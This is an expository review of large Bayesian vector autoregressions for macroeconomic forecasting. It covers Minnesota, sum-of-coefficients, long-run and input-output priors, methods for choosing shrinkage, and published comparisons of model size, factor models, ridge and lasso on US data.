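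This prior is *conjugate*, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions, so it can be calculated from a formula without long simulations. The posterior also keeps the Kronecker product, which saves the most work. For the 223,224 coefficients of the 131-variable VAR, the full table of variances and covariances has about 50 billion entries and would take up 400 gigabytes. With the Kronecker product, the computer only has to invert one table with 1,704 rows and columns, which takes up 23 megabytes. Since the work of inverting a table grows with the cube of its number of rows, this reduces the work by a factor of 131³, or more than two million.

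The drawback is that ϑ must equal 1, because each equation uses the same $\Omega_0$, multiplied by its own error variance. Lagged employment is an "own lag" in the employment equation and an "other lag" in the inflation equation, but it has only one entry in $\Omega_0$. A forecaster therefore cannot loosen the prior on it in one equation and tighten it in the other. Own lags and other lags must be shrunk alike, so the prior cannot include Litterman's tighter shrinkage on the lags of other variables.

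### Imposing the prior with artificial data

Forecasters can impose this prior by adding made-up observations to the dataset and running ordinary least squares on the result. In the example with building permits, let the regression's errors have a variance of 1. A standard error of 0.20 then implies that the squared values of the predictor sum to 1/0.20² = 25, and an estimate of 0.40 implies that its products with the outcome sum to 10. Now add one artificial, or *dummy*, observation in which the predictor is 10 and the outcome is 0. Least squares on the extended data gives

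$$\frac{10 + 10 \times 0}{25 + 10^2} = 0.08$$

This is the same answer as before. The dummy observation represents an imaginary experiment in which a huge rise in permits had no effect on employment. The tighter the prior, the larger the rise.

For the Minnesota prior, the dummy observation for lag ℓ of variable *j* sets that lag to $\ell\sigma_j/\lambda$ and every other predictor to zero. All outcomes are zero, except that the first-lag dummy sets variable *j*'s own outcome to $\delta_j\sigma_j/\lambda$. Further dummies represent the prior for the error covariances and the nearly flat prior for the constant. The 131-variable system has 1,835 of these artificial rows and about 120 months of real data in each ten-year sample. With the artificial rows added, least squares has a unique solution.

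### Priors on several coefficients together

The Minnesota prior restrains each coefficient separately, so it only loosely restrains their sum. With λ = 0.1 and 13 lags, the sum of a variable's own coefficients has a prior standard deviation of about 0.125, which makes a sum of 1.05 quite plausible. But if the sum exceeds one and other variables don't offset it, the variable grows explosively. Small errors of this kind hardly affect next month's forecast but compound over a year or two.

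The *sum-of-coefficients* prior addresses this directly. Rewrite the VAR in terms of monthly changes:

$$\Delta Y_t = c + \Pi Y_{t-1} + \text{terms in past changes} + u_t, \qquad \Pi = A_1 + \dots + A_p - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and Π measures how the levels of the variables affect their next changes. The prior shrinks Π towards zero. If Π were exactly zero, the VAR would use only changes, so Bańbura and colleagues describe the prior as "inexact differencing". Its dummy observation for a wandering variable sets the outcome and all the variable's lags to its average level, and all other predictors to zero. This encodes the belief that a variable that has stayed at one level for a year will probably remain there.

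Bańbura and colleagues added a loose version of this prior to their 131-variable model. Twelve months ahead, the relative squared error fell from 1.93 to 0.92 for the federal funds rate, the US central bank's policy rate, and from 0.78 to 0.50 for employment. One month ahead, the gains were at most 0.02. Larger gains at the longer horizon are expected from a prior that stops small errors from compounding.

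In its strict form, though, the sum-of-coefficients prior rules out lasting relationships between levels. If consumption is unusually high relative to income, a model with Π = 0 has no tendency to bring the two back together. The *initial-observation* prior, which Christopher Sims proposed, is less restrictive. It adds a single dummy observation, with the constant included, in which all the variables are at their starting averages and are forecast to stay there. If consumption starts at 80 and income at 100, this observation is consistent with a rule that pulls consumption back to 80% of income, because consumption is already at that level. The separate rows of the sum-of-coefficients prior, such as the one with consumption at 80 and income at zero, are not consistent with that rule. Many forecasters use both priors with separate tightness settings.

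### Choosing the tightness

The oldest approach is to fix λ in advance, as Litterman did after trying four values on the 1971–1975 forecasts. Carriero and colleagues still did this in 2026, setting λ to 0.10 and multiplying the prior standard deviations for other variables' lags by 0.50. For a system of all 126 variables, they tightened these settings to 0.05 and 0.30. Fixed values are quick and transparent, but a setting that suited seven quarterly US series need not suit another country or a much larger model.

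Bańbura and colleagues instead chose λ by matching in-sample fit. They measured how well a three-variable VAR, estimated by least squares, fitted three key series in the 1960s, then set λ for each larger model so that the model fitted those series equally well. For 131 variables, this required a λ of 0.035. The rule prevents a large model from looking better merely because it has more coefficients. The target fit is arbitrary, but they report similar results for a range of other targets.

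A third approach lets the whole dataset choose. The *marginal likelihood* is the probability density of the observed data for a given λ, averaged over all the coefficient values β that the prior allows:

$$p(y \mid \lambda) = \int p(y \mid \beta)\,p(\beta \mid \lambda)\,d\beta$$

The logarithm of a model's marginal likelihood equals the sum of its log predictive scores from forecasting each observation using the ones before it. A model with a very loose prior fits the past well but would have forecast it badly, so its marginal likelihood is low.

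For example, suppose a hundred unrelated coefficients have least-squares estimates with a typical (root mean square) size of 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.20. Sampling error alone would give the estimates a typical size of about 0.20 even if all the true coefficients were zero. The extra variation must come from the true coefficients, so the marginal likelihood is highest at λ² = 0.25² − 0.20² = 0.0225, or λ = 0.15. If the typical size were only 0.20, the best λ would be zero.

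Maximising still ends with a single λ and treats it as certain. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, treat λ as one more unknown with a prior of its own:

$$p(\lambda \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \lambda)\,p(\lambda)$$

The computer draws a value of λ from this distribution, then draws coefficients given that λ, and repeats. The forecasts therefore average over plausible degrees of shrinkage, and their probability bands include uncertainty about λ. If the prior for λ is flat, its most probable value is the one that maximises the marginal likelihood, $p(y \mid \lambda)$. The method is practical because conjugacy gives a closed-form formula for this likelihood. In their tests, the method forecast about as well as factor models.

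This is the most defensible default of the four because it leaves the least room for choosing a λ that makes the results look good. It is less obviously right for someone who only needs GDP. The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts all its variables jointly, so the λ that works best for a hundred price and employment series may not be the best one for output. Bańbura and colleagues' rule is at least based on the variables of interest.

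### Later priors

Fast estimation required treating own and other lags alike, which was a serious limitation. Chan (2021), in *Asymmetric Conjugate Priors for Large Bayesian VARs*, removed it by splitting the VAR into *n* separate regressions. Chan orders the variables and adds to each equation the current values of the variables that come earlier in the order. These extra predictors absorb the correlations between the errors, so each regression can have its own conjugate prior. The prior on lagged employment, for example, can be loose in one equation and tight in another. Chan also shows how to set the prior so that its implications for the error covariances do not depend on the order.

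With 100 variables and four lags, 10,000 draws from the posterior took 28 seconds on a desktop computer. An earlier algorithm that also allowed a variable's own lags to be treated differently from the lags of other variables took 2,574 seconds, or 43 minutes.

Chan compared three settings on 15 quarterly US series from 1985 to 2019. Converted from variances to standard deviations for a first lag, and with equally volatile variables, they are:

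| Prior | Own lag | Other variable's lag | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both, best value | 0.09 | 0.09 | 4,333.3 |
| Fixed in advance | 0.20 | 0.04 | 4,329.8 |
| Different, best values | 0.24 | 0.07 | 4,341.6 |

The fixed settings are the same as Litterman's, 0.2 for tightness and 0.2 for other variables. They do slightly worse here than a well-chosen symmetric prior, which the fast conjugate version uses. The flexible prior is clearly the best of the three. The data are about 4,000 times as probable under it as under the symmetric prior, a gap of 8.3 log points. This evidence concerns predictive fit within the sample, because Chan then used the model to study financial shocks and did not test its forecasts separately.

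Even an asymmetric Minnesota prior decides in advance which coefficients may be large. If housing permits affect employment after exactly nine months, the prior will shrink that coefficient as hard as any other ninth lag. *Global-local* priors let individual coefficients escape. The best-known one is the horseshoe, which *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) uses in the form

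$$\beta_j \sim N(0,\ \tau^2\psi_j^2), \qquad \tau,\ \psi_j \sim C^+(0,1)$$

The global scale τ shrinks all the coefficients, while the local scale $\psi_j$ affects only coefficient $j$. $C^+$ is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, whose tail is so long that about 8% of local scales exceed 8.

Let the least-squares estimate be 0.40, this time with a standard error of 0.10, and let τ be 0.05. With a local scale of 1, the coefficient shrinks to 0.08. With a local scale of 8, the prior standard deviation is 0.40 and the coefficient shrinks only to 0.38. The model estimates the local scales along with the coefficients, and an estimate as clear as this one favours a large scale. But the posterior no longer has a formula, so the computer has to simulate it.

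The added flexibility has not obviously improved macroeconomic forecasts. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) keeps a Minnesota prior and cites forecasting tests by Cross and colleagues in which that prior outperformed the horseshoe and the Dirichlet–Laplace, another global-local prior. One likely reason is that the basic horseshoe ignores useful knowledge by giving the twelfth lag of an obscure price index the same chance of a large coefficient as a variable's own first lag.

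A different line of work improves on the sum-of-coefficients prior, which discourages every influence of levels on later changes, including useful ones. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri proposed an alternative in *Priors for the long run* (2019). The forecaster lists combinations of the variables in a table *H*, one per row, and the VAR in changes becomes

$$\Delta Y_t = c + \Lambda (H Y_{t-1}) + \text{terms in past changes} + u_t, \qquad \Lambda = \Pi H^{-1}$$

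(Here Λ measures how changes respond to each combination; it has nothing to do with the loadings of a factor model.) The prior has a mean of zero for column *i* of Λ and a standard deviation proportional to

$$\frac{\phi_i}{|H_i\bar{Y}_0|}$$

where $H_i\bar{Y}_0$ is the starting value of combination *i* and $\phi_i$ is its own tightness.

For example, suppose the logarithm of output starts at 9.0 and that of investment at 7.5. Their sum, 16.5, will keep growing with the economy, but their difference, −1.5, should stay fairly stable because investment cannot outgrow output forever. With $\phi_i$ = 1 for both, the prior standard deviations are 0.06 for the sum and 0.67 for the difference, in units of the error's standard deviation. The prior therefore allows the model to respond to an unusual investment share but largely prevents it from responding to the trend. The forecaster need not be certain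 that the share is stable, since each $\phi_i$ can be adjusted using the marginal likelihood.

### A prior from the input-output table

Monti and Van Keirsbilck make ambitious use of the long-run prior in *The transmission of shocks across sectors and the dynamics of sectoral prices*, which the European Central Bank published in August 2026. They model 35 US producer price indices and seven other variables, including consumer prices, oil prices and industrial production. The combinations of variables in their prior come from the input-output table, official statistics on what each industry buys from the others.

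Let $\Omega_{ij}$ be the share of sector *i*'s output value that it spends on inputs from sector *j* (this Ω is unrelated to the prior variances $\Omega_0$). For the sectoral prices, the rows of *H* are then those of $I - \Omega$. If bakers spend 30% of the value of their output on flour and 10% on energy, their row is

$$\log p_{bread} - 0.3\log p_{flour} - 0.1\log p_{energy}$$

which is the price of bread relative to its inputs. When energy prices rise by 10%, bakers' costs rise by 1% directly. If millers spend 20% of the value of their output on energy, flour becomes 2% dearer and adds another 0.6%. The inverse of $I - \Omega$ adds up all such chains. The prior only nudges the VAR towards these relationships, and the data determine how firmly, with a separate tightness for each of the 35 combinations.

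Monti and Van Keirsbilck argue that a factor model may understate how far a shock in one industry spreads to the rest, because it attributes common movements to the factors.

They tested the model on quarterly US consumer price inflation against the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the survey's:

| Quarters ahead | Minnesota prior, 2019 to mid-2021 | Input-output prior, 2019 to mid-2021 | Minnesota prior, 2019–2024 | Input-output prior, 2019–2024 |
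|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 1.92 | 1.09 |

Monti and Van Keirsbilck describe the model's accuracy as comparable to the survey's, which is right for the shorter period, but that period has only ten quarters. When the test includes the inflation surge of 2021–2022 and its aftermath, the model's errors are 9% to 58% larger than the professionals'. The survey's respondents answer in the middle of the quarter and may have the advantage of knowing one more month of inflation, while the model has the advantage of revised data for everything except consumer prices.

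The improvement over the Minnesota prior is more convincing. Over 2019–2024, the input-output prior reduced errors by 6% for the current-quarter nowcast and by 43% four quarters ahead, and the gain grew at each step. A prior about long-run relationships should help most at long horizons, so this pattern suggests that the input-output table adds information about inflation.

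## Whether larger Bayesian VARs forecast better

A prior makes it possible to estimate a VAR with 131 variables, but a VAR with three may forecast employment just as well. Bańbura and colleagues tested this by forecasting the same three US series with models of four sizes.

### The 2010 experiment

The smallest model contains only the three series to be forecast: employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The second, which comes from earlier research on monetary policy, adds commodity prices, the money stock and two measures of bank reserves, making seven variables. The third has 20 variables, including most of the headline figures, such as industrial production, unemployment, housing starts, wages and share prices. The largest has all 131 variables, and many of the added series are more detailed, such as employment by industry.

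Each model has 13 monthly lags and is estimated over ten-year windows. The variables are in levels, mostly in logarithms, and the forecasts cover 1971 to 2003. The three-variable model has no prior. Matching its in-sample fit requires a λ of 0.262 for the model with seven variables, 0.108 for the one with 20 and 0.035 for the one with 131.

The table shows squared errors relative to a random walk with drift. The last column adds the sum-of-coefficients prior, which discourages explosive forecasts.

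| Series and months ahead | 3 variables | 7 | 20 | 131 | 131, with added prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Employment, 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Employment, 6 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Employment, 12 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices, 1 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Consumer prices, 3 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
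| Consumer prices, 6 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Consumer prices, 12 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 | 1.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Federal funds rate, 3 | 1.77 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Federal funds rate, 6 | 2.08 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.92 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 | 2.59 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.93 | 0.92 |

Larger models usually forecast more accurately, but 20 variables are enough for most of the improvement. For employment one month ahead, the error falls by 0.60 between three and 20 variables and by only 0.08 between 20 and 131. For consumer prices, going from 20 to 131 variables makes almost no difference. The main failure is in forecasting the federal funds rate a year ahead, where the largest model beats the random walk only with the added prior.

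Bańbura and colleagues' conclusion that forecasters have no need to go much beyond the 20 main variables is right for prices and interest rates, but it understates how much the largest model improves employment forecasts. Up to six months ahead, its squared errors are 15% to 25% smaller than those of the 20-variable model. One likely reason is that the large dataset breaks employment down by industry, and some industries start to cut jobs before others.

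### A weak three-variable model

The first column of the table makes size look more valuable than it is. With 13 lags and no prior, the three-variable model overfits badly. Economists had a simple remedy for this long before large Bayesian VARs, which is to use fewer lags. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), despite its name, requires no prior. It picks the number of lags *p* that minimizes

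$$\text{BIC}(p) = \ln|\hat{\Sigma}_p| + \frac{\ln T}{T}\,n^2 p$$

where $|\hat{\Sigma}_p|$, the determinant of the estimated error covariance matrix, measures the overall size of the errors. The second term charges a price for every coefficient. With three variables and 120 months, one more lag adds nine coefficients and costs 0.36, so it has to reduce the determinant by at least 30%. With seven variables it adds 49 coefficients and has to reduce the determinant by 86%.

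Choosing the lags this way reduces the three-variable model's one-month-ahead error from 1.14 to 0.73 for employment, from 0.89 to 0.55 for consumer prices and from 1.86 to 0.99 for the federal funds rate. The 131-variable model's errors are still lower, at 0.46, 0.50 and 0.75 respectively, but its advantage for prices is now small.

The remedy matters even more for the seven-variable model. Without a prior, and with all 13 lags, its error for employment is 7.56 one month ahead and 22.3 a year ahead. The textbook formula for overfitting predicts that going from three variables to seven will roughly triple the squared error on new data, but here it rose more than sixfold. With the number of lags chosen by BIC, the two errors are 0.76 and 0.82, about as good overall as the Bayesian version's 0.67 and 1.21.

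A prior helps the smallest model more than lag selection does. With λ = 0.22, the three-variable model has a relative error of 0.58 for employment one month ahead. So shrinkage alone accounts for 0.56 of the 0.68 fall from 1.14 to 0.46, and the other 128 variables account for the remaining 0.12. A year ahead, the small model with shrinkage has a relative error of 0.70, lower than the 0.78 of the 131-variable model without the added prior.

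### Against factor models

Bańbura and colleagues compared the large BVAR with a *factor-augmented VAR* (FAVAR), which adds a few principal components of a large dataset to a small VAR. They extracted the components from all 131 series, after converting persistent series to changes, and added one or three to the three-variable model. They estimated each version with 13 lags and no prior, with the number of lags chosen by BIC, and with 13 lags and a Minnesota prior.

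Without the sum-of-coefficients prior, the large BVAR was more accurate than the best of these six FAVARs in ten of the twelve combinations of series and horizon. For employment three months ahead, the best FAVAR scored 0.50 and the BVAR 0.38. For consumer prices a year ahead, the scores were 0.54 and 0.44. The two exceptions were the federal funds rate at six and twelve months, where adding the prior made the BVAR more accurate than the best FAVAR. However, much of the large BVAR's advantage depends on the 111 variables that the 20-variable BVAR leaves out. For employment, the best FAVAR was slightly more accurate than the 20-variable BVAR at every horizon.

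The comparison omits what was then the most common way to forecast with factors, which was to convert every series to growth rates and regress future growth directly on the factors. Bańbura and colleagues mention earlier work in which this method and Bayesian regression were about equally accurate. They also assume that every series is available up to the same month. They acknowledge that surveys may be more valuable for estimating the current quarter because they come out early. Their results therefore do not show which method is better for nowcasting.

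Another paper fills the first of these gaps. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, used 131 monthly US series covering the same years, ten-year estimation windows and, for employment, the same benchmark. Domenico Giannone is an author of both papers. One of their methods forecasts employment growth from its own past, and another adds factors from the whole dataset. The relative squared errors for employment can be set side by side:

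| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, BIC lags | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Three variables and three factors, BIC lags | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Employment's own past | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Employment's own past and factors | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 131-variable BVAR | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 131-variable BVAR, with added prior | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

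The single equation with factors forecasts nearly as well as the BVAR, and at six and twelve months it clearly beats the BVAR without the added prior. Much of the large BVAR's advantage over the FAVAR therefore seems to come from the kind of factor model used.

Forecasts from employment's own past are also more accurate than those from the three-variable VAR. A year ahead, the random walk's typical error was 2.4 percentage points of employment growth. Using employment's own past reduced it to 2.1 points, adding factors reduced it to 1.8, and the best large BVAR would reduce it to about 1.7. These gains are useful but much smaller than the fall from 1.14 to 0.46 suggests. The two papers' test periods differ slightly, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

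### Later tests of size

Koop (2011), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, repeated the comparison with quarterly data and 3, 20, 40 and 168 variables. He forecast GDP growth, consumer price inflation and the federal funds rate one and four quarters ahead, from 1970 to 2008. Unlike Bańbura and colleagues, he converted the series to changes or growth rates where necessary, and he scored whole probability distributions as well as central forecasts. The table gives his results for GDP growth one quarter ahead, using all earlier data at each date:

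| Model | Relative squared error | Sum of log predictive scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, no prior | 0.65 | −206.4 |
| 20-variable BVAR | 0.56 | −192.3 |
| 40-variable BVAR | 0.51 | −186.6 |
| 168-variable BVAR | 0.52 | −223.8 |
| 3 variables and factors | 0.64 | −195.1 |

The largest model is nearly the best of the five on squared error but the worst on the log score. The gap is even larger for inflation, where the 168-variable model scores −322.3. A version that treats the error variances as known and the covariances as zero, as Litterman did, scores −184.8 with only slightly better central forecasts. Koop explains that the first version estimates so many variances and covariances (14,196 for 168 variables) that its forecast distributions become unnecessarily wide.

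The gap is about 0.88 log points per quarter. A correctly centred normal distribution loses 0.32 log points on average if its standard deviation is twice the right size, and 0.92 if it is four times the right size. By this rough calculation, the large model's inflation bands may have been nearly four times too wide, which would make them useless to a central bank that wants to know the risk of high inflation.

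This problem is probably specific to very large models. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2012), in *Bayesian VARs*, found the reverse with 18 monthly variables. When they fixed the covariances at zero and changed nothing else, root mean squared errors rose by an average of 10.6% and log scores fell by 0.25.

Koop also tried priors that use the data to determine which coefficients to shrink almost to zero. With such a prior, the three-variable model's error for GDP four quarters ahead fell from 0.74 to 0.61, matching the 20-variable BVAR. The 168-variable BVAR's error was 0.54. Across 24 comparisons that differed in series, horizon, estimation window and measure of accuracy, a three-variable model forecast best in nine, and models with 20, 40 and 168 variables did so in five each. Gains beyond 20 variables were usually small or absent. In *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARS (replication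 data)*, the record for the published version, Koop (2013) still favours the simple Minnesota prior for larger models, because it typically forecasts well and needs far less computing.

Factor models forecast best in none of the 24 comparisons, but Koop put them at a disadvantage by adding lags of three factors to the three-variable VAR without any prior. With four lags of each variable and factor, each equation has 25 coefficients, and a ten-year window of quarterly data has only 40 observations. In those windows the relative error for GDP one quarter ahead was 3.10, compared with 1.03 when he used a single lag of the factors. When he used all the earlier data, the single-lag version forecast inflation one quarter ahead about as accurately as the 20-variable BVAR (0.31 against 0.30) and had a better log score. His results are good evidence for shrinkage, but they don't show that a BVAR would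 forecast better than a factor model with equally careful shrinkage.

Carriero and colleagues compared model sizes more fairly because they used a prior for both models. They compared forecasts from an 18-variable model and a seven-variable one from 1986 to early 2010. The smaller model was slightly more accurate on average, but only because it forecast the federal funds rate particularly well. It was more accurate in only 38% of the combinations of series and horizon, and had the better log score in 30%. The extra variables therefore helped more often than they hurt, but the typical difference was small.

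Results from more recent data are similar. In *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic*, Sznajderska and Haug (2023) compared a three-variable model with a 20-variable model, again using a prior for both. One month ahead, the larger model's root mean squared error was 13% lower for industrial production and 18% lower for the interest rate, while for consumer prices the two models were practically equal. Measured in squared errors, as in the 2010 paper, these gains are 25% and 33%. They nevertheless conclude that the gains are small and that the smaller model may be preferable because it is faster. Before the pandemic, only five of 15 differences were statistically significant, four of them for the interest rate.

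Their caution is reasonable, but the test was too short to rule out a useful gain. The pre-pandemic forecasts start between January 2017 and January 2019, a period of about 25 months with no recession. During the pandemic the larger model did much worse, and its root mean squared errors for the interest rate were three to four times those of the small model.

### Benchmark and period

A relative error depends as much on the benchmark as on the model. For consumer prices, the 2010 benchmark forecasts that prices will keep rising at their average pace over the past ten years, which is a poor forecast when inflation has recently changed. If inflation averaged 3% over the past decade, is now 9% and turns out to be 7% next year, the benchmark's forecast of 3% misses by 4 points, while a forecast of unchanged inflation misses by 2. A model that forecasts 6% has a relative squared error of 0.06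 against the first benchmark and 0.25 against the second. The low relative errors for prices in the 2010 experiment, between 0.40 and 0.50 for the largest model, therefore look better than they would against a forecast of unchanged inflation.

D'Agostino and colleagues used that stricter benchmark for inflation and also split their results at 1985, around the start of a long period of milder fluctuations known as the Great Moderation. These are the relative squared errors one year ahead:

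| Series | Own past, 1971–1984 | Own past and factors, 1971–1984 | Own past, 1985–2002 | Own past and factors, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Unemployment | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Employment | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Adding factors roughly halved the errors before 1985 but made three of the four forecasts worse afterward. Employment was still quite predictable, but mainly from its own past. D'Agostino and colleagues attribute the decline in predictability more to changes in the models' coefficients than to smaller shocks, which suggests that the other series had become less informative.

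Because the early errors were much larger, an average over the whole period hides that the factor model did worse than the benchmark over the last 18 years of the sample. The benchmark's mean squared error for inflation a year ahead was 9.43 in the first period and 1.57 in the second, so the first period contributes 82% of the benchmark's total squared error even though it is shorter (168 months against 216). Weighting the factor model's relative errors of 0.44 and 1.32 accordingly gives 0.60, the figure D'Agostino and colleagues report for the full sample.

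The main results of the 2010 experiment are also averages over the whole period, and they probably depend heavily on the 1970s and early 1980s. This is an inference from factor models that used similar data, because D'Agostino and colleagues did not test a large BVAR. The two later comparisons both start after 1985, and the small differences they found are consistent with this inference. But those studies also gave their small models a prior, which made the small models stronger competitors and explains some of the contrast with the 2010 results.

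Before 1985, the Federal Reserve's staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters also predicted output and inflation significantly better than a random walk. For the period after 1985, D'Agostino and colleagues found no significant advantage for either the staff or the survey, except in forecasts of the current quarter.

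## Why shrinkage, factors and variable selection often forecast alike

In the tests on US employment, a single equation with a few factors forecast nearly as well as a Bayesian VAR with all 131 series. The results are similar because both methods use the same weighted averages of the data. They differ mainly in how sharply they discount the averages that explain little of the data's variation.

### Two ways to weight the same averages

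A normal prior with a mean of zero and the same variance for every coefficient leads to *ridge regression*, which picks the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_{t+h} - x_t'\beta)^2 + \nu\sum_j \beta_j^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_\beta^2}$$

Here $y_{t+h}$ is the variable to forecast *h* months ahead, and $x_t$ contains the standardised series. The errors have variance $\sigma_u^2$ and each coefficient has prior variance $\sigma_\beta^2$, so a tighter prior (a smaller $\sigma_\beta^2$) means a larger penalty ν.

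The principal components of the same series give another way to write the forecast. Each component is a weighted sum of the series, or a *direction* in the data, with its own variance *d*. Because the components are uncorrelated with one another, the forecast splits into one term per direction:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\,\hat{\alpha}_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the latest value of component *i*, $\hat{\alpha}_i$ is its least-squares coefficient and $w_i$ is a weight. Least squares gives every direction a weight of 1. Regression on the first *r* principal components gives those a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Ridge regression uses

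$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{d_i + v}, \qquad v = \frac{\nu}{T}$$

with *T* the number of months in the estimation sample. For three directions with variances of 100, 2 and 1, the weights are:

| Variance of the direction | Least squares | One principal component | Ridge, *v* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

The ridge weight comes from weighting the data and the prior by their precision, as in the building permits example. Least squares estimates a direction's effect on the outcome precisely when the direction varies a lot, but the estimate is mostly noise when the direction hardly varies, so the prior then gets most of the weight.

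The Minnesota prior also fits this description once the lags are rescaled. Giving the coefficient on lag ℓ a prior standard deviation of λ/ℓ is equivalent to dividing the data for that lag by ℓ and giving the new coefficient a prior standard deviation of λ. Each equation in a Bayesian VAR is therefore a ridge regression on rescaled data in which older months vary less, except that it shrinks the forecast towards a random walk when $\delta_i$ is 1.

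### When the two forecasts converge

De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, worked out what happens to the ridge forecast as the number of series *n* and the number of months *T* both grow. They assume that all the series are stationary and that sample variances and covariances settle down to their true values at the usual rate. Their other assumptions describe an economy with a few common factors:

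- The outcome depends on today's factors plus an error that none of the series helps to predict.
- Each series is a combination of the factors plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the factors. No series simply duplicates others.
- The factors are *pervasive*, meaning that the variance they contribute to the dataset grows in proportion to *n*.
- The noise in different series may be correlated, but the variance of its largest common direction must grow more slowly than *n*.

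The third assumption separates factors from noise. Suppose that a single factor accounts for half the variance of every standardised series and independent noise for the other half. Each new series then adds 0.5 to the variance of the first direction, which is 0.5*n* + 0.5, while every other direction keeps a variance of 0.5. The table shows the ridge weights on the first direction and on each of the others, with a fixed penalty and with one that grows with *n*:

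| Series | Variance of first direction | Weights, *v* = 1 | Weights, *v* = *n*/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.85 and 0.33 | 0.85 and 0.33 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 0.98 and 0.33 | 0.83 and 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 1.00 and 0.33 | 0.83 and 0.005 |

With a fixed penalty, every noise direction keeps a third of its weight, and with 1,000 series there are 999 of them. A penalty proportional to *n* suppresses the noise but leaves the factor with a weight of only 0.83. To bring that weight up to 1, *v* has to become small relative to *n* as the sample gets longer. It must not do so too quickly, though, because chance correlations in a short sample create large directions of their own. The two conditions are

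$$\frac{v}{n} \to 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{v\sqrt{T}}{n} \to \infty$$

A prior variance of $\sigma_\beta^2 = 1/(c\,n\,T^{1/2+\delta})$ satisfies both, for any positive constant *c* and any δ between 0 and ½. The ridge forecast is then *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the forecast we would make if we could observe the factors. Principal component forecasts approach the same target, so the two forecasts also approach each other. This holds even when there are many more series than months.

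If the noise is so strongly correlated that the fourth assumption fails, the ridge forecast still approaches the best linear forecast from the observed series, which may be worse than the forecast based on the true factors.

The theorem does not guarantee that the two forecasts will be close in a sample of ten years. Even with the best choice of δ, the bound on the error shrinks only with the fourth root of *T*, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many months of data. De Mol and colleagues note that the known bounds for principal components shrink faster, though under stricter assumptions.

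Shrinkage should increase as the dataset grows. When factors are pervasive, every series contains some information about them, so each coefficient should be small and should get smaller as series are added. In the VARs of Bańbura and colleagues, the prior variance fell by a factor of 9.5 as the number of variables rose 6.6-fold, from 20 to 131.

### The test on US data

De Mol and colleagues then compared the methods on the dataset of 131 monthly US series, converted to growth rates or changes where necessary. They forecast industrial production and consumer price inflation 12 months ahead, with ten-year estimation windows and forecasts made from 1970 to 2002. The regressions used only the latest value of each series.

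They also included the *lasso*, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996. It replaces the squared coefficients in the penalty with absolute values:

$$\sum_t (y_{t+h} - x_t'\beta)^2 + \nu\sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The lasso corresponds to a double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than a normal prior. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets any smaller than that amount to exactly zero, so it selects variables. If the amount is 0.10, coefficients of 0.50 and 0.08 become 0.40 and 0. Ridge regression keeps all the variables, and a penalty that halved both coefficients would give 0.25 and 0.04.

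The table shows squared errors relative to a random walk with drift, using the setting of each method that did best over the whole period:

| Target and period | Principal components | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, setting | 10 components | ν = 292 | 10 variables |
| 1971–2002 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1971–1984 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1985–2002 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Inflation, setting | 3 components | ν = 528 | 10 variables |
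| 1971–2002 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1971–1984 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1985–2002 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.14 |

A forecaster in 1970 could not have known these settings, so the errors make all three methods look somewhat better than they would have been in practice. The errors depend heavily on the settings. With 75 principal components the relative error for production is 1.56, and with 75 lasso variables it is 1.10.

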